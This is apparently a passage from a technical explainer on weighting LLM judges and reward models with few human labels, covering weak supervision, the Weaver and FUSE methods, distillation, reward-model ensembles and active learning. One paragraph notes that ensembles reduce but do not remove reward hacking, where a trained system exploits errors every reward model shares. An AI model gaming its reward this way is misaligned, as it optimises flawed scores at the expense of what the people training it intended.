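When the researchers fitted the weights to only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, logistic regression fitted this way picked a correct response 72.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 69.9% from always taking the first response. A naive Bayes classifier, another standard way to fit weights, got 60.2%. A plain average of the scorers, which needs no labels, got 87.0% on the same questions.

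One per cent of the benchmark is five questions, which give 500 labels at 100 responses each. These are less useful for fitting 33 weights than 500 labels spread over more questions, because a scorer that happens to do well on one question looks good on 100 labels at once. The company would have the same problem if it collected its 100 labels on summaries of only five complaints.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

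Weak supervision estimates each scorer's accuracy by comparing the scorers with one another. Suppose the company has three LLM judges, A, B and C, and each picks the better summary in thousands of unlabelled pairs. Their true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, but the company doesn't know this. Assume each judge is equally accurate whichever summary comes first and the judges' errors are independent, so that A is no more likely to be wrong about a pair when B is wrong about it.

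Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rates are

A and B: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A and C: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

B and C: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The company can measure these rates without any labels. To work backwards from them, call 2 × accuracy − 1 a judge's edge, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If errors are independent,

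2 × agreement rate − 1 = one judge's edge × the other judge's edge

The three products are therefore 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that include A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of A's edge:

0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64

A's edge is 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, or accuracies of 80% and 60%. Edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 would produce the same agreement rates, so the company must also assume that most of its judges do better than chance.

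The best weight for each judge is log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)), which is 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.41 for C. If A prefers one summary and B and C prefer the other, the weighted vote picks A's choice by 2.20 to 1.80, while a majority vote would pick the other. A's choice has a 60% chance of being right.

The estimates have some error because the agreement rates come from a sample. The estimate of A's accuracy would typically be off by about 5 points with 1,000 unlabelled pairs, and by about 1.5 with 10,000. Adding pairs requires only more judge calls.

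The calculation gives badly wrong accuracies if the judges share a bias. Suppose B and C both favour longer summaries, which raises their agreement rate from 56% to 66% while their accuracies stay the same. The formulas then give accuracies of about 74% for A, 99% for B and 66% for C, because they treat the extra agreement as evidence that B and C are accurate. B's weight becomes large enough to overrule the other two judges every time, even though A is the best of the three.

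### How Weaver uses agreement

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call their method Weaver. It drops the assumption that a scorer is equally accurate on both kinds of response, and gives each scorer i two unknowns: t_i, the share of correct responses it approves, and f_i, the share of wrong responses it approves. If π is the share of all responses that are correct and errors are independent, then

P(i and j both approve) = π t_i t_j + (1 − π) f_i f_j

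P(i approves) = π t_i + (1 − π) f_i

We get the left-hand sides by counting. The 33 scorers form 528 pairs, which give far more equations than unknowns, and a program searches for the values of t and f that best fit them. Weaver then combines the approvals of each response into a probability that the response is correct.

The equations take approvals as input, but reward models output scores, so Weaver rescales each scorer's output to between 0 and 1 and counts scores above a chosen threshold as approvals. It also drops scorers that approve almost everything or almost nothing, unless correct responses are very common or very rare. In one comparison, dropping both kinds of scorer raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

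Weaver does use a few labels, to estimate π and set the thresholds. Its average accuracy was 84.5% when the researchers estimated π from 1% of the labels and 87.5% when they used 5%, and using more labels didn't raise it further. Taking the first response gave 68.4%, and at least one of the 100 responses was correct for 91.9% of questions. Weaver therefore recovered most of the accuracy the researchers lost by fitting weights to so few labels.

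Weaver's lead over averaging is harder to determine. In the paper's main comparison, Weaver's mean score was 87.7%, against 69.1% for a plain average. But that plain average used only ten reward models, chosen for their high rank on RewardBench, which mostly tests other skills. Later work on the same data showed a much smaller lead over an average of all the scorers.

### Weighting with no labels

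That later work, *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), does without the remaining labels and tries to deal with shared errors. It starts from a 2015 method by Jaffe and colleagues that, like the worked example, relies on independent errors. On Saad-Falcon and colleagues' data, the 2015 method did worse than a plain average in 7 out of 10 tests.

FUSE measures how badly the independence assumption fails. The covariance of two scorers shows how much more often they approve the same responses than unrelated scorers would. A three-way covariance does something similar for three scorers at once. If errors are independent, then for scorers i, j and k the ratio

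three-way covariance of i, j and k/covariance of i and j

depends only on k. The program can therefore hold k fixed, compute the ratio for many pairs of other scorers, and see how much it varies. Any real variation is evidence of dependent errors, and finding it takes no labels.

FUSE then tries to reduce the variation by moving the thresholds. A reward model might share errors with an LLM judge when a score of 0.5 counts as approval, but share fewer when the threshold is 0.8. FUSE next estimates each scorer's accuracy and uses every possible group of three scorers to estimate the probability that each response is correct. It averages these estimates across the groups and fits a logistic regression with the averages as provisional labels. The regression uses the original scores, so it keeps detail that is lost when scores are converted to approvals. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' experiments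 with full labels, logistic regression did 3 to 6 points better on scores than on approvals.

The company would need at least four judges for this check, because with three, each judge can be compared with only one pair of others. It should also have the judges approve or reject single summaries. If they instead choose between two summaries shown in random order, and favour neither position, the three-way covariances are all zero whether or not the judges share errors.

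Lee and colleagues compared FUSE with other methods on five of the question sets from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, using responses from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the five sets.

| How the response is chosen | Labels used | 70B responses | 8B responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 63.1 | 43.4 |
| Most common answer | None | 67.6 | 52.3 |
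| Best single scorer | All, to identify the scorer | 74.2 | 63.1 |
| Plain average | None | 77.9 | 60.1 |
| Logistic regression | 5% of questions | 82.7 | 60.8 |
| Weaver | 5% of questions | 81.8 | 64.3 |
| FUSE | None | 81.9 | 64.4 |

FUSE matched Weaver without using labels, and both beat the plain average by about 4 points. For the larger model, logistic regression did slightly better than either. On MATH500, one of the maths sets, it used up to 2,500 labels, because 5% of that set is 25 questions with 100 responses each. FUSE beat the plain average by only 0.4 points on that set, and logistic regression by 3.8. Labels can still help when scorers differ in ways that their agreement doesn't reveal.

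"No labels" also needs qualifying, because FUSE benefited from labels used earlier. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues assembled the scorers, they used labels to exclude reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. The reward models they kept had also been trained on labels.

Two harder tests used new sets of scorers. One used 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult exam covering many subjects. FUSE picked a correct response from Gemini 3 Pro 54.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random choice and 51.4% for the plain average. With 649 questions, differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

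On 123 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the plain average and FUSE both reached 63.8%, compared with 62.1% for Weaver, 60.2% for logistic regression and 59.7% for the best single scorer. The nine scorers were similar in quality and their errors were nearly independent, so equal weights were close to the best weights. Each problem is worth 0.8 percentage points, so the small leads mean little, but the more complicated methods showed no gain over the plain average.

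Labels from a different task can hurt performance. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from all five sets and gave Weaver labels only from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the 8B responses, Weaver scored 58.4%, against 64.2% for the plain average and 65.2% for FUSE. Even with labels from all five sets, Weaver did worse than the plain average. A single set of weights may not suit such different questions, and FUSE can estimate new weights for each question.

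### Correct answers and matters of taste

Every test of Weaver and FUSE used questions with a correct answer, which helps in two ways that don't apply to the company's summaries. An answer key can label all 100 responses to a question at once, so labelling five questions takes about as much work as writing down five answers. The company would have to have a person judge every summary. Correctness is also the same for everyone, while two members of staff may reasonably prefer different summaries.

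A more basic problem is that weak supervision picks up whatever the scorers have in common. On a maths problem, good scorers most likely agree because they recognise the right answer, but on summaries they might agree because they all score longer or more polished text higher. If every judge mainly responded to length and their remaining errors were independent, FUSE's check would not detect the problem. The method would estimate how accurately each judge detects long summaries and report this as the judge's accuracy at detecting good ones.

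Gehrmann's experiment with news summaries shows that agreement between models can be a misleading sign of accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 89% agreement, but both followed the human raters less closely than the trained metric did. By the formula for balanced judgements, that agreement would put both at about 94% accuracy if they were equally accurate and their errors were independent.

Adding more scorers doesn't solve this. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra scorer helped less, which they attribute to biases the scorers share on hard questions. LLMs from different developers may share preferences because they learned from similar text and similar human feedback.

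The company could instead use its 100 labels to check the estimates. If weak supervision estimates that a judge is 90% accurate, but staff agree with it on only 65 of 100 pairs, the 25-point gap is far larger than the 9-point margin of error. Inconsistent staff may account for some of the gap, but one that large would be a good reason to fit the weights to labels or use an average. This check needs fewer labels than fitting many weights, because it estimates one number at a time.

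### Distilling an ensemble into one small model

Running 33 scorers on every response takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single network of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and response. On GPQA, this network kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using 99.97% less computation for scoring. It runs on one graphics card, whereas each of the largest original scorers needs several.

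This training needed no additional human labels because Weaver supplied a probability for every response. The network was ModernBERT-large. It did poorly when Ryan and colleagues trained it on a few dozen labels, but Weaver could provide tens of thousands of examples.

The company could do the same by having its judges score 50,000 old summaries, combining the scores, and training a small network on them. It would pay for the judge calls only once, and the network would cost as little to run as a direct reward model, though its training targets would come from judges.

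The small network can't correct a bias that all the judges share, and it may add errors of its own. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested theirs on held-out questions from the benchmark used to train it. Lee and colleagues warn that a fixed network may become less accurate when the questions change. FUSE can avoid this by estimating new weights for each question. The company would have to repeat the distillation if its summariser's style changed.

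### Averaging reward models trained on the same labels

Developers can also train several direct reward models on one set of preference labels and average their scores. The models differ because each one starts with different random weights in its final layer, sees the data in a different order, or trains on a different sample of the labels. If each model's error consists of a part that all the models share and an independent part of its own, then

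error variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance/k

where k is the number of models. Suppose the shared variance is 0.6 and the individual variance is 0.4. One model has an error variance of 1.0, three have 0.73 and ten have 0.64. No number of models can bring it below 0.6.

The shared part of the error includes everything the labels got wrong or left out. If staff made careless choices about long summaries, every model learns from those choices. If no label compares a polite summary with a curt one, none of the models has evidence about courtesy. Adding labels can reduce both parts, but adding models reduces only the part caused by chance differences in training.

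Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, tested ensembles of three reward models based on Llama with 7 billion parameters. They compared three designs:

- Three complete networks, which need three times the memory.
- One shared network with three separate scoring layers, which needs hardly more memory than a single model.
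- One shared network with three scoring layers and three sets of small LoRA adjustments, which lets the models differ more.

The researchers used the reward models to choose the best of 50, 100 or 200 responses and to train a system with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 rated the results above a fixed set of GPT-3 responses more often when the reward came from an ensemble. Ensembles of complete networks and LoRA ensembles did best at choosing responses. For reinforcement learning, three complete networks didn't fit in memory, and LoRA ensembles did best.

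They also tried a cautious score, equal to the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation across the three models. This lowers the score of any response the models disagree on, but it worked about as well as the plain average. The main experiments show that an ensemble can get more out of a fixed dataset, but they didn't vary the number of labels, so we can't infer from them how many labels an ensemble saves.

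Two other groups studied ensembles in 2023 as a remedy for overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reached conclusions similar to Zhang and colleagues'. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues compared models that differ from pretraining onwards with models that differ only in fine-tuning. As their subtitle puts it, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". We would expect this from the variance formula, because a system can still exploit an error that every model makes.

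More recent papers mostly use such ensembles to measure uncertainty. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using an ensemble to add information. It trained separate reward models for simulated robots and driving on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. An ensemble of these models can draw on more evidence than any single model has. But the method collects more feedback, because each kind had its own dataset of 10,000 items. A program, not people, generated all of it.

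### Choosing which pairs to label

An ensemble may still reduce the number of human labels needed by showing which examples are most useful to label. If five reward models trained on the same labels all score summary A above summary B, a human label for that pair will probably add little. A label is more likely to help if the models split three to two. Choosing examples this way is a form of active learning, and researchers have reported both large savings in labels and no savings.

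Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran the most relevant test, because it used real human choices. They hid the labels on 92,858 of the comparisons between Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, then let a program reveal 4,096 of the labels. At each step the program drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label on the one that looked most informative. They tried three ways of choosing that pair, two of which used an ensemble. None did significantly better than picking pairs at random.

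They then checked whether the ensemble's disagreement predicted its actual error, and found a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They suspect that the models were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained network. Starting from a pretrained network greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but if this explanation is right, it also makes disagreement a poorer guide to which labels to collect.

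A reward model's prediction for a pair can also be uncertain because people disagree about the pair. Labels on such pairs are close to random, so training on them improves the model little. Gleave and Irving found that this uncertainty varied a lot between pairs and was often large enough to hide the uncertainty that more labels would reduce. They note that their test may understate the benefit of active learning because the program could choose only from existing pairs.

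By contrast, Gleave and Irving report that Christiano and colleagues (2017) found choosing by disagreement helped in about three-quarters of simulated robotics and Atari tasks. Results still depend heavily on the task. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that choosing by disagreement did much worse than random choice on two of 12 simulated control tasks, enough to make its method look worse overall.

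**Recent savings with automatic labels.** The largest reported saving is in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). They had 30 LLMs answer each prompt and used an ensemble of small networks to predict each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. Their two new methods select pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in quality. The resulting data matched or beat data from methods that don't adapt to earlier labels, with as little as a sixth of the labels.

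Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement to decide which prompts need a label at all. Each model in the ensemble votes for the best of 20 responses, and the program computes

disagreement = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₂₀ log p₂₀)

where p₁ is the share of votes for response 1, and so on. If five models all vote for the same response, the result is 0. If they split three to two, it is 0.67. Prompts with high disagreement go to the labeller. For the others, the ensemble supplies its own label, which trains the chatbot but never the ensemble, so that the ensemble doesn't learn from its own guesses.

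With up to 30,000 requested labels, chatbots trained this way beat their starting model more often than chatbots trained with three other methods given the same number of labels. With Llama, the lead over the strongest alternative was small.

These results don't establish that ensembling saves human labels. Melikidze and colleagues used an LLM to supply the labels, while Singhal and colleagues used a reward model both to supply the labels and to judge the winner. Such labellers are more consistent than people, so their labels on close calls are more informative than human ones would be. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses an ensemble to skip reasoning steps it is already confident about, but it also uses an LLM to label the rest.

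**Close calls or large gaps.** Researchers also disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for pairs with nearly equal scores, while Melikidze and colleagues look for large gaps. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, favour moderate gaps between responses that differ widely in their features. The company's logistic regression helps to explain why. The information that one label gives about a feature's weight is

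p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is the predicted probability of the choice. The factor p(1 − p) is highest for a close call, at 0.25, but two nearly identical summaries are a close call too, and comparing them teaches the company almost nothing.

If two summaries differ only in whether the complaint supports them, the feature given a weight of 0.9 earlier, a label provides the most information when the difference is moderate. When they differ by 0.1 standard deviations, a label provides 0.0025 units of information. When they differ by 2 standard deviations, the predicted probability is 0.86 and the label provides 0.49 units. When they differ by 5, the outcome is nearly certain and the information falls to 0.27 units.

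A pair can also have equal total scores but very different features, such as when one summary is much better supported and the other much clearer. A label on such a pair shows directly how staff trade one quality against the other. Shen and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer of a direct reward model and report that it outperformed other selection methods. They also found that comparing responses to different prompts made labels more useful, though staff may find it odd to compare summaries of two unrelated complaints.

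Melikidze and colleagues had another reason to seek large gaps, since they also used the pairs to train chatbots. A chatbot learns more from a clearly good response paired with a clearly bad one. The same pairs may not be best for a team collecting labels only for a reward model.

The company can compute how informative each of thousands of unlabelled pairs would be before asking staff about any of them, and it doesn't need an ensemble of large networks to do so. It should still choose some pairs at random, because a sample of unusually informative pairs gives a misleading estimate of accuracy on ordinary ones. Random pairs can also reveal a fault that all the scorers share, which a search for disagreement would miss. With 100 labels, the company might choose 50 pairs for how informative they are and 50 at random, and measure accuracy only on the random ones.
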